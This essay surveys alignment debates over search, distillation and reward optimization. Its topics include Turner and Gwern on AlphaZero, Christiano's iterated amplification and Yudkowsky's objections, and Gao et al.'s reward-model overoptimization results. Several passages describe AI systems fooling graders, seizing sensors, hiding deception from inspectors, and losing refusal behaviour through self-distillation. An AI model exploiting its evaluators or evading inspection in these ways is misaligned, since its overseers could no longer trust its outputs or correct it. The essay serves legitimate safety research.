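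One commenter objects that modelling a distribution does not make a system benign, since almost any behaviour can be described that way. A network trained to copy a superintelligent system's actions would be amortized and might still be dangerous. The commenter thinks Millidge has attributed a property of today's networks to the method. Another reader doubts that we can infer how networks will behave on unfamiliar data from their predictable improvement on familiar data.

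Another objection applies directly to search and distillation. When an agent learns from its own experience, extra computation mostly produces more experience. If that experience includes the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, the agent will learn to produce them. Removing them from the dataset may then be as hard as keeping the search away from them.

This objection seems right to me for expert iteration, where the search generates the dataset. Millidge's argument depends on data that make dangerous actions improbable, and a search that exploits its evaluator will produce data that make them more likely. But the distilled network, used without search, does not look for new exploits each time it acts. It can only repeat or extend those it has already learned, and programmers can inspect the data before training the network.

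Millidge also classifies policy gradients as amortized, because they use rewards only to update a policy that then acts without searching. His distinction therefore puts a distilled network in the same category as a network trained by REINFORCE. This gives a reason to worry about search at run time, but it does not support the view that distillation is safer than direct outcome reinforcement.

He adds that amortized training might produce a network that does direct optimization internally. In 2022 he thought this would be difficult within a single pass through a network, which has a fixed length, but easier across several passes if the model could write notes to itself. Researchers have since looked for planning inside trained networks, and their findings affect how reassuring it is to call a network "amortized".

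### Turner and Gwern on AlphaZero

The dispute about AlphaZero grew out of *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that training a network with rewards does not by itself make the network seek reward. A reward changes the weights, and the resulting network may value the task, something correlated with the task, or something else. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which update a policy without using a model of the environment to plan.

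Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that the essay's conclusion fails for systems that plan. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post about how AI systems might develop long-term goals, he points out that AlphaZero searches a tree of moves toward finished games, which a fixed rule scores as won or lost. He concludes that AlphaZero optimizes for winning, whatever process tuned its weights. He also quotes Turner's concession that certain planning algorithms "do optimize the reward".

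Turner replied that his concession covered algorithms that search on the reward itself, applying it at the leaves of the search tree. He agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from such a search. AlphaZero mostly searches using a learned evaluator, and he thinks this does not make the whole system optimize the signal the evaluator was trained on. It might optimize something that correlated with winning in the past, such as capturing pieces.

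Gwern answers that MCTS converges on the best play as the number of simulations grows. With enough search, the program reaches the actual ends of games, and those results outweigh any errors in the evaluator. On this view, the network is only a cache of search results that saves the program from recomputing them. He points out that MCTS programs tend to give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win more secure, which a program that optimized captures or the margin of victory would not do.

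### One position searched three ways

A small example shows what each claim depends on. Suppose a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the program must choose between a quiet move and capturing a rook. The quiet move leads to a draw if both sides play well. After the capture, one of the opponent's two replies lets the program win and the other checkmates it. The evaluator gives the quiet position 0.1 and the position after the capture 0.8, because the side with an extra rook usually won in training.

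| Search | Quiet move | Capture | Choice | Result against best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after one move and uses the evaluator | 0.1 | 0.8 | Capture | Loss |
| Continues to the end under the real rules | 0 | −1 | Quiet move | Draw |
| Continues to the end using a model that misses the checkmate | 0 | +1 | Capture | Loss |

MCTS moves from the first row toward the second by averaging simulation results. The first simulation through the capture returns the evaluator's 0.8. If the next two find the checkmate, the average becomes (0.8 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.4, which is already worse than the quiet move. The evaluator's mistake counts for less with each additional visit, which Gwern's argument depends on.

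In the third row, the program has learned the rules from observation and missed one of them. Searching to the end now makes the program more confident in the losing move than the evaluator was. Gwern's convergence argument therefore holds only if the search has an exact model of what each action leads to and can reach the endings and score them correctly.

The evaluator is the same in all three rows, so the network alone doesn't determine what the program optimizes. Turner's description fits the one-move search, which takes the rook because its evaluator overrates extra rooks. Gwern's description fits the full search under the real rules. If programmers changed which results counted as wins, the full search would play for the new result immediately, while the one-move search would keep taking rooks until someone retrained the evaluator.

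AlphaZero does both, depending on the stage of the game. Many of its simulations reach finished games near the end, but in the opening nearly all of them stop early and use the evaluator's estimate. If the checkmate were ten turns away, with 20 plausible moves at each turn, there would be about 10 trillion lines to check, far more than AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move could cover. A selective search might still find the right line, but it is guided by the same network that overrated the capture.

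Gwern also relies on training to correct the evaluator from real game results. But in self-play, the opponent uses the same network. If neither side sees the checkmate, the player who captured may go on to win, and the value output will learn that the capture was good.

### Errors that survive in solved games

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, looked for this kind of error in Connect Four and Chomp, two games where a solver can compute perfect play. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. They trained ordinary AlphaZero programs on each game and compared the moves in 60 full games of self-play per setting, from three training runs, with the solver's choices.

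None of the 60 games was perfect in Connect Four or on either of two rectangular Chomp boards. The program's moves matched the solver's in 79% of Connect Four positions, and in 61% and 47% of the positions with a winning move on the two Chomp boards. In Chomp, the first move of every game was a mistake, and play became reliably correct only once few squares remained. We would expect this if the search corrects the network where it can reach the end of the game and repeats the network's errors elsewhere.

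Some training signals also appeared to be bad. In 117 of 814 Connect Four positions that the solver judged lost, the player to move went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage, so the value output learned from a win in a position that is lost under perfect play. In Chomp this happened in only 3% to 4% of lost positions, yet the Chomp programs matched the solver less often, so bad training signals cannot explain all of the errors.

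Kong and colleagues then trained another version with the solver's best moves as an additional target. It played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board, but still none in Connect Four. Even the version that played perfectly on the 10×11 board chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random play. These errors are a problem for the comparison with a cache, because an ordinary cache returns a result only for an input it has stored, while a network also outputs a move in positions that nobody has searched.

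Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of search, so their results do not refute the claim that unlimited search converges. They also tested only two small games. The Connect Four comparison may be too strict, since the solver scores quicker wins higher and AlphaZero is not rewarded for speed. Chomp has no such ambiguity, and it meets both of Gwern's conditions, exact rules and a correct score at the end. In Chomp, a search-and-distillation loop still settled into play that was wrong from the first move.

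### What remains for open-ended tasks

Outside games, the two conditions can fail separately. A program that searches for a formal mathematical proof has exact rules and a checker that can verify the finished proof, so Gwern's argument carries over well. Essay writing also has exact rules, since adding a word to a text gives a known new text, but a learned reward model usually scores the finished essay. Even the final score is then an estimate, so searching further risks overoptimization.

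Running a business fails both conditions, because nobody has an exact model of customers and competitors, and the real result may arrive years later. Millidge notes that planning also works poorly when there are very many possible actions, when chance matters, or when some information is hidden. According to a reply under his post, small errors in a prediction compound over long horizons, which is why practical control systems make a new plan after each step. Replanning lets a system use real observations, but it cannot undo harm already done.

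A commenter in the *Non-myopia stories* thread listed three conditions under which choosing actions with an internal model would be the best policy. The model must be accurate enough that the actions it rates highest are really good, nothing in the environment can exploit the model's errors, and no easier policy can do better with the same computation. The commenter doubts that all three hold in any realistic setting, and thinks the first fails even in Go, where researchers have found ways to beat strong programs.

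Gwern considers these conditions either easy to meet or just as troublesome for systems that do not plan. He says that accuracy at the extremes rarely matters, because most choices offer nothing to maximize without limit. For example, a rat in a T-shaped maze can only go left or right. Overrating an action can even help, since the agent tries it and learns. He adds that opponents can also exploit a policy that never plans, and that policy gradients can take more resources to train than planning does.

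The reply about exploitation seems correct, but whether the one about accuracy holds depends on the task. With two options, an evaluator must make a large mistake about one of them to cause a bad choice. With billions of possible plans, rare mistakes are enough to cause one. Trying an overrated action teaches the agent something only if the agent sees the true result, and it is a sensible way to learn only if the failure is tolerable.

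For open-ended tasks, Turner is usually right that the search optimizes a learned estimate of the outcome and not the outcome itself. This is not reassuring in itself, because designers have to worry about the estimate's errors as well as whether they specified the outcome well. Gwern is right that real outcomes can correct those errors over time, but only the errors that lead to outcomes someone observes and feeds back into training.

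### Building an agent to maximize a grader's score

Turner himself thinks searching against an evaluator is dangerous. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he considers a design where an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many a plan will produce, perhaps by predicting how many a very intelligent person would expect. Suppose also that training succeeds in making the actor care only about high scores.

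Such an actor does not value diamonds themselves. It will prefer any plan that would mislead the grader into predicting an enormous number of diamonds to an honest plan with a lower score. Turner is 95% confident that graders for real tasks will have inputs that mislead them like this, because there are exponentially many possible plans, the actor may be superintelligent, and real tasks lack crisp definitions. The designers then have to keep strengthening the grader against an actor that, by their own design, looks for plans that fool it.

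He would prefer an agent that values diamonds directly. For instance, it might have learned to plan a route to a diamond whenever it notices one nearby. It could still predict the consequences of its plans and compare them, but a high score would be a by-product of looking for diamonds. He compares this to a person who wants an enjoyable evening. The person may choose the plan that feels best, but does so to enjoy the evening, not to have a plan that feels good.

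A search that selects harder is more likely to return a misleading plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, which gives 10²⁰ possible plans, and the grader rates one misleading plan in every trillion plans above all the honest ones. An exhaustive search is certain to return one of these 100 million misleading plans. Best-of-16 from randomly chosen plans would return one about 16 times in a trillion.

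Distillation weakens this protection. Under the idealized equivalence described earlier, ten rounds of best-of-16 amount to one choice among 1.1 trillion plans, and that choice would be a misleading plan about two times in three. A real network might take much longer to reach that rate, because it can miss rare plans. But plans that mislead the grader slightly could lead the network toward plans that mislead the grader more.

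A critic commenting on Turner's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) said that alignment researchers will still have to find a way to get the benefits of planning without the danger. Turner answered that he does not think anyone can or needs to avoid planning. He objects to making a grader's output the agent's goal.

The best reply to Turner is that his preferred design can fail in a similar way. Designers who want an agent to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds. The agent could then value the pictures directly, and it would plan for them as effectively as another agent would plan to mislead a grader. Critics who make this point add that a grader only has to withstand the plans that a particular agent can find, so it does not have to be perfect.

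Turner's defenders respond that the design with a grader faces both problems, since training must still instill the desire for high scores and the grader must then resist attack. They are right that more can go wrong with this design, but that doesn't show which design is more likely to fail, because programmers may find it easier to replace a faulty grader than to find a wrong value inside a network.

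## Arguments over whether repeated amplification and distillation keeps a policy aligned

Any procedure that improves a policy can replace the search for high scores in this kind of loop, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has based a proposal for safe AI on this. The debate over his proposal is mostly about whether a policy that starts out aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, stays aligned after many rounds.

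### Christiano's fixed-point argument

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano treats tree search as one example of an improvement step, repeated until the policy approaches a fixed point. If the first policy is aligned, and neither the improvement nor the training destroys alignment at any step, then every later policy is aligned too. This avoids the need to write a reward function that captures everything people care about, which reinforcing outcomes directly would require.

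The argument's conclusion about safety depends entirely on its assumptions about the two steps, since a fixed point can be a bad policy. With best-of-n and an unchanging reward model, the fixed point is a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer, and a policy gradient without a KL penalty moves toward the same policy. The argument therefore favours the loop over direct outcome reinforcement only if the improvement step does something other than search for high scores.

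Christiano excludes MCTS that pursues a simple real-world goal. Ofer, a commenter on the post, explained that this is because MCTS maximizes whatever function the programmers give it, and strong enough optimization of an imperfect function does not preserve alignment. Christiano has elsewhere described a system with this problem. It trains a policy and a value function roughly as AlphaZero does, along with a model that predicts future observations and a reward function that predicts how people would score them. It then searches for long sequences of actions with high predicted scores. People judge those sequences by what the sensors show, and controlling the sensors may be easier than improving the world. Policy-gradient training on the same reward would create the same incentive to control the sensors, but search might find a way to do so sooner because it compares plans before the system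 acts on any of them.

He is more hopeful about letting a policy think longer, provided the policy starts close enough to alignment for the extra thought to promote alignment. Such a loop could be safer than direct outcome reinforcement, even if it changed the policy a lot, because no step would select for a score.

A proof that training converges does not show that the resulting policy is aligned. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses language models that learn from their own ratings, and bounds the risk that a model still assigns too little probability to its own optimal response after a given number of rounds. This bound concerns only agreement with the model's own judgement, so if that judgement is wrong, the model converges on a wrong answer.

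### Iterated distillation and amplification

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is Christiano's plan for a loop that satisfies the assumptions. A summary by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra begins with a trade-off between ability and risk. An agent that learns from the long-term consequences of its actions can discover strategies beyond human ability, but it optimizes whatever imperfect objective its designers specified. An agent that imitates people is less risky but also less capable. IDA aims to exceed human ability using only imitation or similarly narrow training.

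Cotra's example is a personal assistant. A person, H, trains a model A to do an assistant's work as H would do it. The model knows nothing that H does not, but it is fast and H can run many copies. H might have one copy schedule meetings, another order lunch and another balance a budget, and then combine their work into better decisions than H could reach alone. A new model learns to reproduce the decisions of the whole group, and H starts again with copies of the new model. Each round is

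A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

If H consults two copies each time, and the first model contributes nothing, the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. Twenty rounds would give a group of about a million.

Christiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, gives a smaller example. A model cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together, the person and the model have answered a question that the model could not answer alone, without generating many answers and selecting the one with the highest score.

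Cotra writes that for IDA to work, distillation and amplification must both preserve alignment, and at least some people must be able to reach arbitrarily high ability by repeating the process. Directly reinforcing outcomes gives a policy an incentive to exploit its reward, which IDA avoids if these conditions hold. But they have to hold in every round. If each round had a 1% chance of destroying alignment and nothing could restore it, a policy would have a 37% chance of staying aligned for 100 rounds.

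### What corrects errors during amplification

Alex Mennen argues that a loop of amplification and distillation can repair some of its own errors. He distinguishes how well a Go program plays from what it is trying to achieve. A weak program can still be aligned if it is trying to win. A capable but misaligned program would skilfully steer games toward positions with some other property. One could build such a program by running MCTS on a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily.

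AlphaGo Zero does a little of this whenever its value network overrates a bad position, because the search looks for ways to reach it. But the positions that follow turn out to be worse than the network predicted, and training lowers the estimate. Mennen concludes that amplification improves both capability and alignment, while distillation reduces both because the network only approximates the search. The program improves overall because the gains are larger than the losses. He suggests that IDA should aim for the same balance, since a perfect distillation step may be impossible.

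How far errors accumulate depends on whether amplification repairs them. Suppose each distillation adds errors in 2% of situations and each amplification repairs a fifth of the existing errors. The error rate then levels off at 10%. Without any repair, it reaches 50% after 25 rounds. If the search instead exploits errors, making existing ones 20% more common each round, the rate passes 50% in ten rounds.

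Mennen's analysis shows how a loop of amplification and distillation can keep a policy aligned, but it does not show that the loop is safer than direct outcome reinforcement in Go. A policy gradient method learns from the same game results, so they can correct its errors too. The comparison is harder in tasks that have no such results.

In IDA, the human overseer has to make the corrections. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so the program always gets a signal from outside its own judgement. A simulated consultation between copies of a model has no such outside result. Another commenter suggested that the chain of consultations eventually reaches a person without a model to ask. Steiner agreed that this helps when people produce the training data, but said it doesn't help when the system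 only simulates them. Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable.

Models seem to be poor judges of their own progress. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had language models repeatedly make changes to themselves that they judged to be improvements. At 20 points in a 101-iteration run, a blind judge compared GPT-4o's versions before and after a change and could never tell them apart. The judge rated GPT-5.1's changed versions worse more often than better. Both models accepted changes on the basis of a single generated conversation, without accounting for variation between conversations. The wording of their core values stayed stable, but that is weak evidence about their behaviour. IDA keeps a person in the loop partly to prevent this sort of drift, though the person may struggle to judge work that combines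 the reasoning of a million simulated assistants.

The improvement step also changes as the loop runs, because each new model joins the group that trains the next. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when an improvement procedure changes, its safety guarantees need checking again. It treats as an open question whether goals are preserved over long sequences of such changes.

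### Whether distillation can be made safe

A network that learns from a perfectly aligned overseer might still not be aligned. Ofer raised this objection to Christiano's argument, saying that an arbitrary supervised learning step is not safe and that making it safe is probably the hardest part of the scheme. Supervised learning rewards a network for matching the overseer's answers on the training data. A network with a different goal could match them there and behave differently elsewhere, as the agent in the earlier example did after learning to seek red objects instead of doors. Direct outcome reinforcement has the same weakness, so by this argument distillation is no safer than it.

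*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) tested a training loop without a reward, in which one language model was both teacher and student. The teacher saw a short cue along with each prompt, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student learned to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions without seeing the cue. The updated student then became the next teacher. Training used 20 harmful requests that the original models had refused or answered safely. Neither cue made the original models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

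Repeating this step nevertheless made the models much less safe. On a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, training on answers the teacher wrote with the "Excellent" cue raised compliance from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. A simulated user who praised the model's refusals also raised Qwen3's compliance, to as much as 64%. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", did not produce this rise.

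Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported results from the stage of training with the highest combined harm score on validation data, which partly explains the size of these effects. Harmless prompts caused the problem when the team selected them for their expected effect, but not when they were randomly generated. The cues also did not make the teacher more capable, and no overseer checked the student between rounds, so this was not a full test of IDA. But it shows that a loop can lose alignment without any reward to exploit, so taking the reward away removes only one of the ways direct outcome reinforcement can go wrong.

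Christiano's answer to the distillation problem, from 2018, is to combine imitation with methods for preventing catastrophic behaviour. He is mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a network uses its intelligence to do harm, and less with ordinary mistakes. He proposes three methods:

- In adversarial training, a second system looks for inputs that make the policy fail badly, and the policy trains on what it finds. Some failures may be too rare to find. If the Nth failure took 2ᴺ seconds to discover, the fortieth would take about 35,000 years.
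- Verification looks for a proof that no input causes the bad behaviour. This requires a precise definition of bad behaviour, which is hard to provide. Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition, and building up such models one round at a time.
- Transparency means examining what the network computes. Christiano argues that gradient descent can make a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something during training, so a capacity for skilled harm should leave signs that an overseer could find there.

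All three methods are easier if the overseer is more capable than the policy it checks, and amplification is supposed to ensure this. Christiano thought each method looked very difficult, but he saw no convincing obstacle to any of them. One commenter doubted that any of them could provide guarantees at scale, and thought transparency would add some safety but would not reveal every way a model could fail. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also points out that adding a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss gives only an average guarantee, and only for situations like those in training.

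*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes a trial of the first method on a narrow task. People used a software tool to help them look for descriptions of injuries that a classifier had failed to filter out of generated text, and the researchers trained the classifier on those failures. A policy that does many tasks would need protection against far more failures than a filter for one kind of text.

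Ofer replied that a distillation step with enough protections to be trustworthy would probably be uncompetitive, because developers who accepted any network that performed well could search more designs and would tend to get stronger systems. In 2019, Ofer guessed that there was a 5% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned general AI this way in at most twice the time it would need to build an unrestricted one, a 30% chance that it would need at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would need at most a hundred times as long. These rough guesses assume that distillation uses only supervised learning and the protections that make it safe. In 2017, Christiano had put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents at perhaps as high as 50%.

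The same reply applies to direct outcome reinforcement, since a developer who wants to make it safe must also spend resources on checks. Distillation has the practical advantage that the overseer can work out what the network should have answered to any test question and compare that with its actual answer. When a network learns from outcomes alone, there may be no correct answer to compare with. With either method, the overseer can check only the questions it thinks to ask.

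### Imitating the overseer or seeking its approval

The same amplified overseer can train a policy either by providing answers for it to copy or by rating the policy's own answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares both methods with ordinary reinforcement learning. He asks whether a model trained by each method would pursue the intended objective and whether the method could compete with less careful ones.

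In imitative amplification, the model M learns to reproduce Amp(M), the answer of a human who can consult M. With unlimited data, training and model size, M approaches a tree of humans consulting one another, so all the optimization should come from the humans. In Hubinger's first version, the amplified overseer periodically inspects the model for deception. A model that had already become deceptive might hide it, so his second version makes the inspection part of training, to steer the model away from deception before it starts. This risks teaching the model to pass the inspection without being safe.

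In approval-based amplification, the model learns to maximize the rating that Amp(M) gives it. The limit is a tree of humans and models, in which each model seeks the approval of the humans and models below it. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is aligned. The training directly rewards a model for fooling the human, which could make it more prone to deception or to hiding its reasoning. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues more generally that when overseers provide the feedback, exploiting them becomes part of the training objective. But this training may also help oversight, because a model that learns to give the overseer useful information could help it inspect more effectively.

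Training on approval may be more competitive than training on examples, because people can often recognize a good idea that they could not have produced. Ratings might therefore teach a model more and lead it to ideas that people could not have come up with. They might also lead it to bad ideas that are convincing, and if those took a long time to fail, approval would look better than it was.

Hubinger's baseline is training a model with reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards cooperation and honesty, then inspecting the finished model. He thinks inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned a simple substitute for the intended goal, but probably not one that actively deceived its inspectors. Approval-based training carries less risk of long-term scheming than this baseline because it can reward each answer separately. Imitation also avoids rewarding the model for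 fooling its overseer.

That benefit depends on where the copied answers come from. If a program draws many answers and trains the policy to imitate the one the overseer rates highest, the method selects for approval even though it trains by imitation. As shown above, imitating answers that pass a check can start with the same update as REINFORCE. Expert iteration with a learned reward model therefore shares much of the risk that Hubinger attributes to approval. His case for imitation applies only when the overseer produces its answer without selecting heavily for a high rating.

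### Yudkowsky's challenge to capability amplification

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the loop would preserve alignment even with imitation. His first objection is that a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. If good people carry out the steps of a large computer program by hand, and none of them understands what the program does, their good intentions cannot affect what it does. Similarly, each simulated person in IDA might work for only a day and see only a small part of the problem.

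*Capability amplification* describes a similar difficulty. Christiano asks how people who had never encountered calculus could collectively write a good textbook on general relativity if each worked for only one day. Perhaps none of them could understand the theory in a day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many people. He calls this a hard problem.

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that his own argument does not assume that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, so he wants to begin with weak agents that do not optimize in harmful ways, combine them without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. He conceded that if a group of aligned agents carried out a misaligned search, the original problem would remain. The two disagree about whether people can break difficult thinking into small pieces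 without such a search, and Christiano proposed settling this with experiments on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky also rejects AlphaGo as a model for the scheme, because he thinks AlphaGo's alignment comes from the exact definition of winning at the end of the search. He contrasts it with an imagined network whose Go moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. Programmers could train another network to predict its state after 100 steps and start from there, but if its judgement stopped improving, nothing outside the network would reveal that it was still playing badly. Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He does not consider this a serious limit, because he expects people's thinking to converge on good enough answers.

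On distillation, Yudkowsky grants that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person and would avoid the usual problems of reinforcement learning. But a system capable of exact imitation would have to be extremely powerful, and someone would first have to make it safe. An inexact imitation isn't guaranteed to be trustworthy. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates a computer's memory to send phone signals. It is easy to test that the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else. Similarly, an imitation that merely seemed human to other people could hide anything they couldn't detect.

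Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is not plausible and said his scheme does not rely on it. He wants a stronger overseer, with access to the model's internal workings, to detect harmful side effects, and the worst-case methods to find situations where they might occur. An imperfect copy could then make many mistakes without pursuing a harmful goal. Yudkowsky had understood an earlier version to need around a million different predictors to check one another, which would take a million times as much computation. Christiano had since become pessimistic about that approach, and said even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make a scheme fail.

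Defenders of the scheme also stress that each round requires only a small step, from one aligned system to a slightly more capable one. A commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would agree that an aligned system with an IQ of 199 would help build one with an IQ of 200, but would doubt that anyone could build the IQ 199 system. Even the learner that produces the initial, fairly dumb model might need to be powerful enough to develop its own goals.

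If Yudkowsky is right, IDA would need a solution to inner misalignment before its first round, just as direct outcome reinforcement would. Christiano replied that most of the difficulties Yudkowsky raised affect other approaches too. Neither claimed to know how quickly the safety of exact imitation disappears as the copy becomes less exact, and IDA's advantage over direct outcome reinforcement depends largely on that rate.

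## Experiments on searching and training against a learned reward model

Researchers can measure how quickly selection finds an evaluator's errors if they know both the evaluator's score and the true quality of a very large number of answers. Paying people to judge that many answers would cost too much, so most experiments treat the scores of a second, larger reward model as the true quality.

### A large reward model in place of human judges

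Gao and colleagues designed the experiment that later studies copy. They took a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. On 90,000 of those pairs they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies, which learn from the gold scores but cannot reproduce them exactly, stand in for reward models trained on human preferences.

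Gao and colleagues then optimized answers against each proxy in two ways, both starting from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already been trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. The search method was best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000. The training method was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In the main runs, PPO had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The gold model scored the results but did not influence the optimization. They shifted and scaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and gold scores had a variance of 1.

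With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single sample was a rambling passage about mussels. The best of 10 by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with nearly four times the sponge's proxy score and a negative gold score. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

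### The shape of the two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. The bracket is the average gain per unit of distance. With best-of-n, it shrinks by the same amount for every further unit of distance, so the curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the bracket shrinks by the same amount every time the distance doubles, which is a much slower decline. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. (The second formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

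The table shows both shapes, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n and α = 0.55 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. These coefficients were chosen for round numbers and do not come from the experiment.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.09 |
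| 36 | 6 | −3.00 | 1.15 |

Nobody could follow the best-of-n column to the end in practice, because 16 nats would already take about 24 million draws per answer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with 60,000 draws, and the results matched the formula's prediction at 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under the same optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In this experiment, the damage depended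 mostly on the evaluator's quality. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so the finding may not extend to much stronger policies.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score raises the true score and the noise in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true score, and the true score keeps rising however hard the selection. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where a cue such as length no longer correlates with quality. This fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that the evaluator's error depends on how good the answer is.

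### Why KL divergence cannot rank the methods

For the same improvement in gold score, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If KL divergence is the measure of optimization pressure, best-of-n is therefore the harsher method, because at a given divergence it is further along the rise and fall of the gold score.

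The two curves look much more alike when the horizontal axis is the proxy score, which both methods optimize. Reinforcement learning begins with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needs a bigger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n, but it reaches a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with reward, and those changes still add to the KL divergence. Suppose a model has ten independent, harmless stylistic habits, such as opening with "Sure", that each appear in half of its answers, and training happens to make each one appear either always or never. Each habit adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for a total of 6.9 nats. That is more than the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000, with no effect on quality. Best-of-n adds very little KL divergence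 of this kind, because it changes an answer's probability only according to the answer's rank by reward. Conversely, a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

Search's shorter distance from the original policy is therefore weak evidence that it applies less pressure than reinforcement learning. Best-of-1,000 stays within 6 nats of the original policy, while a policy-gradient run can travel many times as far, but much of that extra distance may be incidental. At equal proxy scores, the two methods lose about the same amount of true quality. If anything, reinforcement learning does better, because its gold score peaks higher.

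Best-of-n has a practical limit that PPO lacks, because few people would draw enough samples to go far past the peak. Distillation removes this limit. Its rounds compound, so an idealized loop with a fixed reward model could go slightly beyond the most extreme search in the experiment after four rounds of best-of-16. Gao and colleagues did not train on the selected samples, so their results cover only the search half of such a loop. A network that copied those samples imperfectly would probably pick up incidental changes as well, and its KL divergence might then look more like PPO's.

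They also tested whether an explicit KL penalty protects a PPO run. At any given distance, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but did not improve the gold score. It made the run settle earlier, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Retraining the evaluator looks more promising in theory. If a PPO run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each stage, the formula implies that the final gold score rises by β·d·log k. In the table's last row, four stages would add about 1.7 to a score of 1.15. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances of the stages add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction. AlphaZero does something comparable when it retrains its value network on new game results.

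### How much search an evaluator can bear

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain in true score grows in proportion to

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed between the optimized policy and the starting one.

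Their proof treats the true scores of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The starting policy knows nothing about the scores. Two limits then apply:

- A policy that is K nats away from the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, the data carry information about roughly 2pM suitable ones. The best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

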